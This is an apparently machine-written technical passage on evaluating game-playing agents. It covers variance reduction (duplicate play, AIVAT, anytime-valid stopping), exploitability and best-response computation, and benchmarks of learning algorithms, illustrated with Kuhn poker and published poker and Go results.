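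A developer who only wants the best agent doesn't need a full ranking. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons*, look for the best *k* of *n* agents. A mistake means ranking some agent in the top group below one outside it, so only *k*(*n* − *k*) pairs matter directly. For the best of ten agents, that is 9 pairs out of 45. They model the allocation of comparisons as a game in which a designer chooses the allocation and an adversary picks the pair most likely to be in the wrong order. Their algorithm learns the equilibrium of this game as results come in. As the permitted error shrinks to zero, it needs no more comparisons than the theoretical minimum.

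Every schedule needs at least the minimum number of games. For two agents whose results are roughly normal with standard deviation σ, the minimum is $2\sigma^2\ln(1/\delta)/\Delta^2$ games. For Caller and Bluffer at 95% confidence, this is about 1,900 hands, although the formula is exact only in the limit of very small error probabilities. Goldberger and Rudi also assume a positive gap between the last agent in the group and the first one outside it, but they allow ties elsewhere in the list.

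Their model gives every agent a single hidden strength, so the ranking of Tight, Bluffer and Caller depends on the schedule, as it does under Elo. If all three pairs play equal numbers of hands, fitting strengths to the chips ranks Bluffer first. If Caller and Bluffer, the closest pair, play more than two and a half times as many hands as each of the other pairs, Caller comes first. An adaptive scheduler chooses these proportions as it runs, so more data won't necessarily correct the ranking in a cyclic pool.

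*Learning to Identify Top Elo Ratings* (Yan, Du and colleagues, 2022) also concentrates games on the strongest players. It uses Elo's small update after each game, so the work per game stays constant, whereas refitting all the ratings takes longer as the record grows. The paper extends the method to cyclic results with multidimensional Elo.

### Filling in pairings nobody has played

All these methods except the last two need some games for every line-up, which becomes impractical with hundreds of agents. In *Estimating α-Rank from A Few Entries with Low Rank Matrix Completion*, Du, Yan and colleagues (2021) observe that similar agents get similar results, so each row of the payoff table is nearly a combination of a few basic patterns. The number of patterns is the table's rank. A table of pure Elo differences or a single disc game has rank two, however many agents it lists.

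One algorithm plays a random selection of pairs, finds the low-rank table that best fits the results and runs α-Rank on the completed table. For *n* agents and rank *r*, a number of pairs proportional to $nr\log n$ is provably enough. On a selection of payoff tables from real games, with exact results for the pairs played, the algorithm needed 60% to 80% fewer entries than the full table. These included the table of 888 AlphaStar agents, which it approximated with rank 32 although the table's actual rank is 888.

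Kuhn poker, with 64 policies, is also listed as a table of full rank, but the exact table cannot have a rank above 14. A first-seat policy affects average results only through six numbers: for each of the three cards, the chance of betting it and the chance of checking and later calling with it. A second-seat policy has six numbers of its own. Results are linear in each set, so each seat adds at most seven to the rank once we include a constant. The remaining 50 dimensions are almost certainly noise, since each entry comes from 100 simulated deals per seating. The ranks in such lists therefore depend partly on how many games the evaluator played, and a low-rank fit can remove some of the noise as well as fill in missing entries.

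When the results are noisy, Du and colleagues' theorem reduces the number of pairs that must play but not the number of games per pair, which contains the same very large factors as Rowland and colleagues' bound for finite α. Matrix completion also does not help with a very small pool. Any antisymmetric table of three agents has rank two or zero, so the results of two Kuhn pairings do not constrain the third.

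In an initial test of the same idea on the soccer agents, Rowland and colleagues usually got the most accurate rankings by filling in the missing log-odds of winning, the scale multidimensional Elo uses. They suggest matrix completion when not every line-up can play even once, and bandit methods otherwise.

Ma and colleagues estimate a separate payoff table for each context, and they also have to fill gaps because judges have compared only some of the pairs. They train a model to predict the payoffs, then correct its predictions with the judges' verdicts, so the method doesn't need a verdict for every pair.

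### Which rating method learns fastest

The choice of rating method also affects how many games an evaluator needs. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* measured this for agents that perform many tasks. In each round an algorithm samples the noisy scores of two agents on one task and reports a ranking. The error runs from 0 to 1 and combines mistakes about which agents belong in the top three with mistakes about their order. These are the averages over 10,000 rounds, with eight agents in both experiments:

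| Method | Artificial data, 50 tasks | Simulated Atari scores, 57 games |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.003 | 0.242 |
| Elo | 0.009 | 0.033 |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.012 | 0.019 |
| Nash averaging | 0.124 | 0.241 |

The Nash averaging figure for Atari comes from a version that updates after every result. Elo did reasonably well in both experiments. The plain average was best in the other experiment but worst on Atari, because Atari scores vary in ways that don't average out across games.

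The comparison favours some methods, however. Atari agents have no true ranking, so the researchers used as the reference the ranking that differs least from the orderings in the individual games. Soft Condorcet Optimization minimises a smooth version of almost the same difference. Nash averaging concentrates on the tasks that agents find hardest, so part of its distance from the reference comes from its different aim and would remain even with more data.

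Most of the algorithms in the study picked tasks and agents at random. When the agents' rankings differed greatly from task to task, an algorithm that picked a small, representative set of tasks had the lowest error, 0.037 compared with 0.050 for Elo.

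## Taking luck out of match results

When Caller plays Bluffer, the higher card wins all twelve possible hands, so the two policies only affect whether the loser loses one chip or two. This is why Caller's edge of 1/12 of a chip per hand is so small next to the standard deviation of about 1.5 chips. It takes about 1,300 hands for the edge to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for calling a result real.

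The number of hands needed is proportional to the variance, so halving the standard deviation cuts it to a quarter.

### Replaying deals with the seats swapped

In a duplicate match, the players play every deal twice, swapping seats so that each gets the cards the other had. Suppose the first seat gets the J and the second the K. Caller loses one chip in the first seat and wins two in the second, a net gain of one for the pair of hands. Across the six deals, Caller's net results for the pairs are +1, +1, +1, 0, −1 and −1. The edge now reaches two standard errors after 116 pairs, or 232 hands.

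Duplicate play usually helps less in larger games. *Baseline* (Davidson, Archibald and Bowling, 2013) analysed 21 pairings from the two-player no-limit event of the 2011 Annual Computer Poker Competition. Duplicate play lowered the standard error by 2% to 33%. The median reduction was 9%, which saves less than a fifth of the hands needed for the same precision. In a three-player event, where each deal needs six seatings, duplicate play raised the standard error for five of the nine programs. *Seeding for Success* (Goodman, Perez-Liebana and Lucas, 2025) estimated the effect of replaying the same shuffle in eleven tabletop games scored by wins. Replaying cut the variance by more than half in poker but by less than a fifth in each of the other ten games.

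The method also needs players who forget the first time they played a deal. Organisers of human matches get around this by using pairs of people. In 2015 four professionals played 80,000 hands against the program Claudico, each with a partner who played the same hands with the cards reversed (Ganzfried, 2015, *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*). The professionals won 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of two forced bets that open a hand). Even so, *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) describes the result as only on the edge of statistical significance.

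A paired score also doesn't show how each partner did. In one 1,000-hand match that Davidson and colleagues analysed, one professional lost heavily and the other roughly broke even, but the team's score was a clear loss. Pairing has a different problem with language models, because they can adapt to earlier hands. *Game Arena* plays 10,000 deals twice for each pair of models, but the models can read the earlier hands of a 100-hand session, so the two playings become less alike.

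### Subtracting the luck of the deal

An evaluator can instead play each deal once and adjust the result for how good the cards were. Statisticians call the adjustment a control variate, meaning a quantity that moves with the result and has a known average. Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues, in *Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance*, developed the idea for games. Let *x* be a player's result, $p(o)$ the known probability of each deal *o*, and $u(o)$ any estimate of what that deal is worth to the player. The corrected result is

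$$\hat x = x + \sum_{o'} p(o')\,u(o') - u(o).$$

The correction averages zero over the deals:

$$\sum_o p(o)\Big[\sum_{o'} p(o')\,u(o') - u(o)\Big] = \sum_{o'} p(o')\,u(o') - \sum_o p(o)\,u(o) = 0.$$

The corrected average is therefore unbiased whatever numbers *u* contains, meaning it equals the true average in the long run, though poor estimates make it noisier.

For Caller against Bluffer, a crude estimate is that the higher card is worth one chip and the lower card minus one. The table compares that estimate with better and worse ones. Caller's corrected average is 1/12 in every row.

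| Estimated value of the deal | Standard deviation in chips | Hands until the edge is two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain chips) | 1.50 | 1,300 |
| +1 for the higher card, −1 for the lower | 0.64 | 240 |
| The same, multiplied by 17/12 | 0.49 | 140 |
| −1 for the higher card, +1 for the lower | 2.47 | 3,500 |
| The exact result of the deal | 0 | 1 |

The crude estimate does about as well as duplicate play. The multiplier 17/12 is the covariance of the result and the estimate divided by the estimate's variance, which is always the best constant. Using it multiplies the variance of the result by $1-\rho^2$, where ρ is the correlation between result and estimate, here 0.95.

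The last row is possible because neither agent randomises, so the cards and seats determine the result. A perfect correction therefore gives exactly 1/12 on every hand. An evaluator who knew the results for every combination of cards and seats could average them to get the payoff table entry without playing any hands.

For real poker, Davidson and colleagues get the values from any available program by letting it play both sides of the same deals. In a zero-sum game where every seating is equally likely, the program's results average zero. The method lowered the standard error by 22% to 50% for all nine programs in the three-player event, where duplicate play often failed. It also works for a single human player. In two-player no-limit poker, it usually did slightly worse than duplicate play.

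### AIVAT

Good poker players randomise their actions, and correcting for the cards does not remove the luck in those choices. When the evaluator knows a player's policy, AIVAT (action-informed value assessment tool) treats that player's choices as chance events too.

Suppose Kuhn's equilibrium policy holds a Q and faces a bet from Bluffer. Bluffer bets a J and a K equally often, so calling averages 0 and folding costs 1. The policy calls one time in three, which makes the situation worth −2/3 on average. If the policy calls, AIVAT subtracts 2/3 from the result, and if it folds, AIVAT adds 1/3. These corrections average zero. With one correction for every such point *h* in a hand, the score is

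$$\hat x = x + \sum_h \Big(\sum_a p_h(a)\,u_h(a) - u_h(a_h)\Big),$$

where $a_h$ is the card dealt or the action taken at *h*. The opponent's choices get no correction if the evaluator doesn't know their probabilities.

The full method, AIVAT, also averages over the cards that the player with the known policy could have held. Suppose Caller checks a Q, the equilibrium policy bets, and Caller calls. The policy always bets a K and bets a J one time in three. Caller cannot see the card and would call either way, so a K is three times as likely as a J, and the policy's average result is (3 × 2 − 1 × 2)/4 = +1. AIVAT starts from +1 whichever card the policy held. Burch and colleagues prove that the estimate remains unbiased, so a player can't look better by adapting its play to the scoring method.

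They measured how much each method lowered the standard deviation, using 100,000 hands for AIVAT in Leduc poker and a million hands in no-limit hold'em:

| Match | Cards only | Cards and possible holdings | AIVAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, equilibrium policy v. itself | 34% | 45% | 99.8% |
| Leduc, equilibrium policy v. random caller and raiser | 23% | 25% | 75% |
| No-limit hold'em, weak program v. itself | 18% | 38% | 69% |
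| No-limit hold'em, weak program v. stronger one | 18% | 39% | 68% |

The near-perfect figure is a best case because the value estimates came from the same policy that was playing. Against the random opponent those estimates were wrong, and AIVAT's advantage shrank. Knowing the random player's policy as well made the reduction in standard deviation slightly smaller, 69% instead of 75%, probably because the estimates fitted that player's choices so badly. With a 69% reduction, about a tenth as many hands are needed for the same precision.

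### Matches against professionals

DeepStack, the first program to beat professionals at no-limit hold'em, played 44,852 hands against 33 of them. It won 492 ± 220 thousandths of a big blind per hand when measured by chips won, and 486 ± 40 after AIVAT adjusted for luck (95% intervals). Burch and colleagues report that AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 85%, which means 44 times fewer hands are needed for the same precision. The two intervals, which cover all 33 professionals, imply closer to 30 times fewer.

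AIVAT made the biggest difference in results against individual opponents. Against one professional who finished all 3,000 hands, DeepStack was behind by 65 ± 648 based on chips won, but ahead by 126 ± 103 after correction. After correction, it was ahead of all eleven professionals who finished, ten of them by a significant margin.

DeepStack also played 28 matches in which chips carried over from hand to hand until one player had none, winning 14 and losing 14. To correct these results for luck with AIVAT, Burch and colleagues used a player's share of the chips as an estimate of its chance of winning. They estimated that DeepStack had a 59% chance of winning a match, plus or minus 1.8 percentage points.

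Correcting for luck can also shrink a winning margin. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* reports that the professional Dong Kim lost a 7,500-hand match by 358 ± 188 in chips but by only 165 ± 69 after variance reduction (± one standard error). Kim's pay depended on the corrected score, so luck with the cards affected it less.

### Value estimates chosen after the match

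The proof that the correction averages zero assumes that the value estimates do not depend on the hand they correct. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) deliberately violated this assumption by fitting the estimates to the same 10,000 hands they were correcting, which were played between the program Pluribus and human professionals. With one set of estimates, all 14 players appeared to win more than two big blinds per hand, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. With other sets, they could make any player appear to have either won or lost with overwhelming statistical significance. They conclude that an evaluator must set the estimates before seeing the data.

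The same hands show how much AIVAT depends on knowing the policy. Measured in chips, Pluribus lost 70 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 88. Its developers knew its action probabilities, and with AIVAT they estimated a win of 48 with a standard error of 25. Kim and Sandholm did not have the probabilities and could correct only for the cards. With value estimates learned from other hands in the data, their standard error was 99, higher than for plain chips. Giving less weight to hands with uncertain estimates lowered it to 75. They report that this reduces the number of hands needed by 43%, but that is relative to the standard error of 99. Compared with plain chips, the reduction is about 27%.

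### Stopping as soon as the evidence is enough

Libratus, another poker program, played 120,000 hands against professionals over 20 days because the match organisers had fixed the number in advance. *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) combines AIVAT with a rule that lets an evaluator stop early.

An evaluator cannot keep checking an ordinary 95% interval and stop when it excludes zero, because each check is another chance to be wrong. The researchers simulated 2,000 evaluations of agents with no real edge, each up to 5,000 hands long. An evaluator who checked after every hand from the thirtieth onwards declared a winner or loser in 61% of them, typically after about 59 hands.

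AV-AIVAT uses a confidence sequence instead, a series of intervals $CI_t$, one for each number of hands *t*, that satisfies

$$P(\mu \in CI_t \text{ for every } t) \ge 95\%,$$

where μ is the true average. An evaluator can look after every hand and stop at any time, which is what "anytime-valid" (the "AV" in the name) means. The price is a wider interval. With the paper's default settings, the interval for Caller against Bluffer narrows to ±1/12 of a chip after about 3,050 hands of plain chips, compared with 1,300 for an ordinary interval. With the crude higher-card correction it takes about 570.

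The value estimates can also improve during the match, as long as the estimates for each hand use only earlier hands. That restriction keeps the correction unbiased and avoids Kim and Sandholm's problem. In 100 simulated runs of 8,192 Leduc poker hands each, the interval narrowed to ±0.1 chips after a median of 3,078 hands with fixed estimates, 2,280 with updated ones and 1,786 with perfect ones, but it never narrowed that far with uncorrected chip results.

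The "74× cheaper" in the paper's title compares AIVAT-corrected results with plain chips under the same stopping rule, not AV-AIVAT with ordinary AIVAT. The data were 71,439 hands that 15 configurations of language-model agents played against one strong program, on a platform built to score such agents with AIVAT (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026, *GTO Wizard Benchmark*). Li and colleagues replayed each run in 200 random orders and counted the hands until the interval narrowed to ±1 big blind per hand. Plain chips needed a median of 74 times as many hands as AIVAT-corrected results (range 55 to 98 across runs). AIVAT alone cut the variance by a median factor of 54, so most of the saving comes from the correction rather than the stopping rule.

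The factor of 74 also relies on an approximate confidence sequence, whose 95% guarantee holds only in the limit of many hands. Corrected results reached ±0.5 big blinds after a median of 56.5 hands, which is far from that limit. When the researchers removed any real edge from the corrected results, this sequence wrongly excluded zero in 12% of tests on average instead of 5%.

An exact confidence sequence avoids the approximation but saves much less, with a median factor of 1.37. It requires a number *B* that no single result can exceed, and its half-width after *t* hands is at least

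$$\frac{4B\ln(2/\alpha)}{t},$$

where α is 0.05 for a 95% guarantee. With *B* at 200 big blinds, the size of each player's stack, reaching ±1 takes at least 2,950 hands however small the variance is.

Even the factor of 1.37 is not fully guaranteed. A player cannot lose more than 200 big blinds in a hand, but a corrected result could in principle exceed that. For Leduc poker, Li and colleagues prove a limit of 117 chips on corrected results, compared with 13 on plain ones. With that limit, the exact interval is still ±0.435 chips after 4,000 hands, far too wide to detect the true average of −0.005 in their test match.

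For no-limit poker, the evidence comes from recorded hands that the researchers took from a single platform, shuffled and replayed, so no evaluator stopped a match early. Shuffling also removes any dependence between hands, such as when an agent adapts to its opponent over a session. So far the method covers only two-player matches, and it requires the exact probabilities of every chance event or choice it corrects for.

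## Exploitability: what a best opponent could win

A correction such as AIVAT can remove nearly all the noise from a match result, but the result still covers only the two programs that played. An evaluator who knows a policy's action probabilities can instead calculate its exploitability, which is how much the best possible opponent would win against it. Exploitability doesn't depend on a pool of agents, so adding clones or leaving out a strong rival doesn't change it.

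Write $u(\sigma',\sigma)$ for the average winnings of an opponent who plays σ′ against σ, and *v* for the value of the game to that opponent, which is what it wins when both sides play equilibrium policies. The exploitability of σ is

$$\varepsilon(\sigma)=\max_{\sigma'}u(\sigma',\sigma)-v.$$

In a two-player zero-sum game, exploitability is never negative, and it is zero exactly when σ is an equilibrium policy. If the players swap seats, *v* is zero, and exploitability is what a best response wins on average. Published figures can differ by a factor of two because OpenSpiel, a widely used library of games, reports the sum over both seats under the name NashConv. *StratFormer* (2026) halves that figure to get exploitability per player.

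The best opponent knows a player's policy, meaning how the player would act with any given hand, but not which hand the player holds (Samuel Sokota of Carnegie Mellon University, quoted in MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists*, 2026).

### Computing a best response to hidden cards

The responder has to choose one action for every situation it can distinguish, without knowing which cards the opponent holds. The calculation has three steps:

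1. For each situation, list the cards the opponent could hold.
2. Weight each possibility by the chance that the deal and the opponent's own choices lead there.
3. Starting from the last decisions in the game, pick the action with the highest weighted total, and use that total when comparing earlier actions.

The responder's own earlier choices do not affect the weights, because they multiply every option in a situation by the same factor.

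Suppose the responder sits second in Kuhn poker, holds a Q and faces a bet. The first player has a J or a K, and the deal makes both equally likely. All the policies in the next table bet a K, so what matters is how often they bet a J. The totals are in chips, added over the two deals:

| First player | Bets a J | Total if the responder calls | Total if it folds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | never | −2 | −1 |
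| Kuhn's equilibrium policy (γ = 1) | one time in three | −4/3 | −4/3 |
| Bluffer | always | 0 | −2 |

The responder should fold against Tight and call against Bluffer. Against the equilibrium policy, both actions have the same expected payoff, so the responder gains nothing from knowing the policy. A player who could see Bluffer's cards would do even better by calling when Bluffer holds a J and folding when it holds a K, but this is not a legal policy because the responder can't see those cards. An evaluator who picked the best action separately for each hidden card would therefore overstate the exploitability.

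Working backwards matters when the value of an early action depends on a later one. Suppose the responder sits first with a K against Bluffer. If it bets, Bluffer folds both J and Q, so the responder wins one chip in each deal, for a total of two. If it checks, Bluffer bets the J, and the responder can call and win two chips. It also wins one chip from the Q, for a total of three. The responder therefore has to work out the value of the call before it can tell that checking is better.

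### The Kuhn players

Repeating this for every card and both seats gives the exploitability of each policy. The two middle columns show what the best response wins over the six deals in each seat.

| Policy | Responder sits first | Responder sits second | Exploitability (chips per hand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluffer | +2 | +3 | 5/12 |
| Tight | +1 | +2 | 3/12 |
| Caller | +1 | +1 | 2/12 |
| Equilibrium mixture of the three | −1/6 | +2/3 | 1/24 |
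| Kuhn's equilibrium policy | −1/3 | +1/3 | 0 |

Bluffer has the highest average winnings in the pool and is also the most exploitable, but the payoff table doesn't show its exploitability. Bluffer's worst result there is a loss of 1/12 to Caller, while Tight's worst is 3/12 and Caller's is 2/12, so an evaluator using the table to find the safest agent would pick Bluffer. The pool contains a best response to Tight (Bluffer) and one to Caller (Tight), but no agent in it sets a trap with a K, so Bluffer's main weaknesses go largely unexploited.

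The equilibrium mixture of the three agents in the payoff table breaks even against each of them, but a best response from outside the pool wins 1/24 of a chip per hand against it. The mixture calls a bet with a Q half the time in both seats, which is too rarely when it sits first and too often when it sits second. The best response exploits this by bluffing with a J only when it sits second. An opponent who always bluffs with a J in both seats, or never does, gains in one seat exactly what it loses in the other. Every agent in the pool plays a J the same way in both seats, so the payoff table cannot reveal the weakness.

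Exploitability also separates agents that tie under equilibrium ratings, where Tight, Bluffer and Caller all score zero.

### Games too large for an exact answer

Computing an exact best response ordinarily requires visiting every point in the game. That is easy in Leduc poker, where players can face 936 distinguishable situations, but heads-up (two-player) limit Texas hold'em, which has fixed bet sizes, has about 10<sup>14</sup> decision points. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) introduced an exact method that often avoids visiting the whole game tree and can be split across many processors.

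Their method let researchers measure the exploitability of programs that had already done well against people. Polaris beat human professionals at limit hold'em in 2008, yet its exploitability was roughly a quarter of a big bet per game, according to course slides from Swarthmore College. Researchers could also measure progress towards an equilibrium directly. In 2015 the program Cepheus essentially solved the game, using more than 900 years of processor time.

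In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any number of their remaining chips, and the game has more than 10<sup>160</sup> decision points. Nobody can compute an exact best response to a program that plays the full game. Evaluators instead build an opponent that is good at beating the program and measure how much that opponent wins.

### Local best response

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, built such an opponent without any training. Their local best response tracks the probability that the program holds each of the 1,326 possible two-card hands. After each action by the program, the method multiplies each hand's probability by the chance that the program would have acted that way with that hand, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. This Bayesian update is exact because the evaluator has access to the program's policy.

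Local best response then looks one action ahead and assumes that both players will check or call until the end. Let *w* be its chance of winning against the remaining hands, *P* the pot and *c* the cost of calling. Calling is worth

$$wP-(1-w)c.$$

For a raise of *a* chips, let *f* be the chance that the program folds, and *w′* the chance of winning against the hands that don't fold. The raise is worth

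$$fP+(1-f)\left[w'(P+a)-(1-w')(c+a)\right].$$

It picks the best of these and folds if none is positive. Because it always plays a legal policy, it can't win more on average than a best response. Its winnings are therefore a lower bound on the program's exploitability, apart from the sampling error of a finite match.

In Kuhn poker, the bound can fall short of exploitability. When local best response acts first with a K against Bluffer, it values a check at 2 because it assumes both players will check and the K will win the pot. It also values a bet at 2 because Bluffer folds. The value for checking does not account for Bluffer betting a J after a check. If local best response breaks the tie by betting, it wins 4/12 of a chip per hand, although Bluffer's exploitability is 5/12.

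Lisý and Bowling tested four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition. The results are in thousandths of a big blind per hand, and a program that folded every hand would lose 750.

| What local best response may do | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 |
| Also bet the pot or all its chips, in the last two rounds only | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 |
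| Choose among 56 bet sizes in any round | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 |
| Choose among 56 bet sizes, in the last two rounds only | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 |

They concluded that each program was exploitable for more than 3,180 thousandths of a blind per hand, at least four times what a player would lose by folding every hand. By contrast, fewer than 24 thousandths separated the top three programs of 2016 when they played one another.

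The programs had solved a smaller version of the game, which groups similar hands together and allows only a few bet sizes, and they translated real bets into the nearest allowed ones. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) attributes the large losses to the translation, but Lisý and Bowling's results point more to the grouping of hands. Local best response still won more than 4,700 from each of the two Hyperborean programs when it used only bets from their smaller games, which needed no translation.

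The table also shows how much the bound depends on the set-up. Giving local best response more options in the early rounds made it win far less, because it bets too much too soon and makes opponents fold hands that would have lost more later. Against a program that always calls, with 200 big blinds per player, a best response waits until all the cards are dealt and bets everything whenever it is the favourite, winning about 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response won 34 when it could bet in every round and 49 when it could bet only in the last two.

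Another program in the study did not group hands but still used only four actions. When the researchers limited the opponent to those actions, a full best response won 90 thousandths of a blind per hand, while local best response lost 536. A loss by local best response therefore doesn't show that a program is hard to exploit. With 56 bet sizes, local best response won 2,403 from the same program.

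### Learning a best response

If the program's policy never changes, an opponent can treat the program as part of the environment and learn to beat it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with winnings as the reward. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) combines this idea with search. The method tracks the exact probabilities of the program's hidden cards and plays out many possible continuations, while a neural network trained along the way estimates how good the resulting positions are. It doesn't need hand-written rules of thumb for each game, like those Lisý and Bowling wrote for poker.

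In games small enough to check, the method usually found at least 95% of the true exploitability. Against a reproduction of Slumbot 2016, it won 1,259 thousandths of a blind per hand. Local best response won less than that when it could bet in every round, but it won 4,020, more than three times as much, when the researchers made it wait to bet. So a general method that used roughly 130 of Google's specialised machine-learning chips per experiment missed most of a weakness that a simple poker-specific rule had already found.

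Two Go agents differed in how their position-evaluating networks were trained. One won only 23% of its games against the other, but a learned opponent beat it only about 20% of the time, compared with 40% for the head-to-head winner. Developers who kept the winner would apparently have kept the more exploitable agent. However, training the opponent in stages, first against a version of the agent that barely searched ahead and then against stronger and stronger versions, raised its win rate to about 90%. The earlier win rates were therefore loose lower bounds on exploitability, and they are weak evidence about which agent is less exploitable.

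A learned best response can also fail completely. *NashDreamer* (2026) trained ten responses against each agent on a fixed budget and reported the one that won most. Averaging the ten gave a looser bound, but the same method was still least exploitable at every stage of training in both test games, Battleship and the card game Goofspiel. For one method at one stage, the responses to two of its ten trained agents did worse on average than those agents' own policies would have done, so the budget was too small to measure anything about those two agents.

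How hard a weakness is to find may matter as well as its size. In Leduc poker, Timbers and colleagues compared always folding, which has an exploitability of 1, with a strategy from an unfinished equilibrium calculation, which has an exploitability of 1.01. The two are almost equally weak in the worst case, but a learned opponent took longer to exploit the unfinished strategy.

### Exact results for five larger games

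Most research on learning algorithms for hidden-information games has measured exploitability only in games about the size of Leduc poker. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier work, and the largest game in that list with exact results has 24,576 distinguishable situations. For bigger games, researchers had to rely on matches between agents, which are hard to interpret because agents can beat one another in cycles.

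Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that computes exact exploitability for five games with between 6 and 27 million situations. One is Liar's Dice, in which players bid on dice, some of which they cannot see. The other four are versions of tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex, played on 3×3 boards, in which players cannot see each other's moves. In the "abrupt" versions, a player who tries to move onto an occupied cell loses the turn.

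The software computes a best response without storing the game tree. It writes each player's policy as a list of numbers, one for each sequence of that player's own actions, so the average payoff is $x^\top A y$, where *x* and *y* are the two players' policies and *A* is a payoff matrix. The product $Ay$ contains the weighted totals that the first player needs for a best response to *y*, and the software generates the entries of *A* on demand. The lists are about a thousand times smaller than the game trees, and computing a best response takes less than a minute on a 24-core machine.

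Rudolph and colleagues used the software to compare two families of algorithms. Policy gradient methods are general-purpose and shift a policy in small steps towards actions that have earned high rewards, with a bonus for staying random. They tested three of these, PPO, PPG and MMD. The specialised methods adapt procedures that provably converge to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. NFSP learns to respond to the average of its past policies, PSRO adds best responses to a growing pool, and ESCHER adjusts each action according to how much a player regrets not having taken it. A seventh algorithm, R-NaD, is a less standard policy gradient method designed for such games.

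Each of the 35 combinations of game and algorithm was tested with 50 settings and three random seeds, and the best five settings were then run again with ten new seeds. This took 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each, 5,250 for tuning and 1,750 for the final results. None of the four other algorithms outperformed the generic methods in exploitability. NFSP and R-NaD came close in some games, but ESCHER was uncompetitive in all five games and PSRO in most.

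The payoffs run from −1 to 1, so an exploitability of 1 means that some opponent wins every game. With its median setting, PSRO scored 0.99 or 1 in all four board games. Only about a tenth of its settings scored below 0.72 to 0.80, depending on the game, although in Dark Hex several settings found an equilibrium with some random seeds and not with others. MMD's reported approximate exploitability was about 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex. The MMD agents were still far from perfect play, since solvers that store every situation in a table reach about 0.001 or lower in all four games.

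The researchers also matched selected agents against one another. PPO's average result per game was:

| Game | v. NFSP | v. ESCHER | v. PSRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | +0.09 | +0.32 | +0.49 |
| Dark Hex | +0.22 | +0.52 | +0.31 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | +0.19 | +0.26 | +0.33 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | +0.28 | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | +0.10 | +0.18 | +0.28 |

PPO, PPG and MMD stayed within 0.03 of one another in every game. Here the family that is stronger by exploitability is also stronger in the match results.

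The result surprised many because PPO had usually been a weak baseline in this field. One likely reason for its weak results is the randomness bonus. The generic methods did best with a bonus between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in seven popular libraries range from 0 to 0.01. In a game where predictable play loses, a policy that settles into fixed patterns too early is easy to exploit, as Bluffer is.

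The study is strong evidence about these implementations on these games, but Rudolph and colleagues do not say it settles the question. Four of the five games are alike, they tested only one representative of each specialised approach though dozens of variants exist, and all the algorithms still seemed to be improving after 10 million steps. They also expected the generic methods to win, and started their search from a randomness bonus already known to work well for MMD. They published the code and every run so that others can check the results.

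Later work has used similar tests to compare new algorithms. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a policy gradient method, VRPO, with over 15% lower exact exploitability than PPO, PPG and MMD for about 5% more computation. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) argues that the five games in Rudolph and colleagues' benchmark need little exploration, because a learner can find rewards by chance without a long run of correct moves. It provides longer games whose exploitability can still be computed quickly. An algorithm that does well on the benchmark may therefore struggle when rewards are rare.

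### Safe play and profit

A policy with zero exploitability can still fail to profit from weak opponents. The equilibrium policy for Kuhn poker breaks even against Tight, Bluffer and Caller, although a well-chosen opponent could win between 2/12 and 5/12 of a chip per hand from each. Ranking by exploitability puts the equilibrium policy first, even though other policies would win more against Bluffer.

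A policy that exploits an opponent becomes exploitable too. The best response to Bluffer would lose 4/12 of a chip per hand to an opponent who knew about it, more than Tight or Caller would lose.

Some policies compromise between the two. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) calls a policy ε-safe if its exploitability is at most ε. Suppose a player follows Kuhn's equilibrium policy except that it always calls with a Q when sitting second, instead of one time in three. It wins 1/9 of a chip per hand from Bluffer, more than Caller wins, and no opponent can win more than 1/18 from it. If the opponent is actually Tight, the player loses the full 1/18, because Tight bets only with a K.

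Programs can make this kind of adjustment during play. The program in Ganzfried and Sandholm's *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games* first assumes that the opponent plays an equilibrium policy. It updates this model as it observes how often the opponent takes each action, and keeps playing a best response to it. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) trains a poker agent against a varied pool of weak opponents and gives it the previous hands as input. The agent wins more from weak opponents, including types it never trained against, and does no worse against equilibrium opponents.

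That last result is a weak test of safety, however, because Bluffer, the most exploitable agent in the pool, also at least breaks even against Kuhn's equilibrium policy. An equilibrium opponent doesn't adjust its play to exploit weaknesses, so measuring how much an adaptive agent could lose requires training an opponent against it.

### More than two players

With three or more players, an equilibrium policy no longer guarantees anything to the player who uses it. Suppose three people each show heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them one chip. If all three toss fair coins, everyone breaks even on average and nobody can gain by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if two players always show heads, the one who still tosses a coin differs from them half the time and loses an average of one chip per round.

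The usual formula for *N* players, which Li and colleagues compute exactly for three- and four-player Kuhn poker, averages what each player could gain by changing alone:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\left(\max_{\sigma_i'}u_i(\sigma_i',\sigma_{-i})-u_i(\sigma)\right).$$

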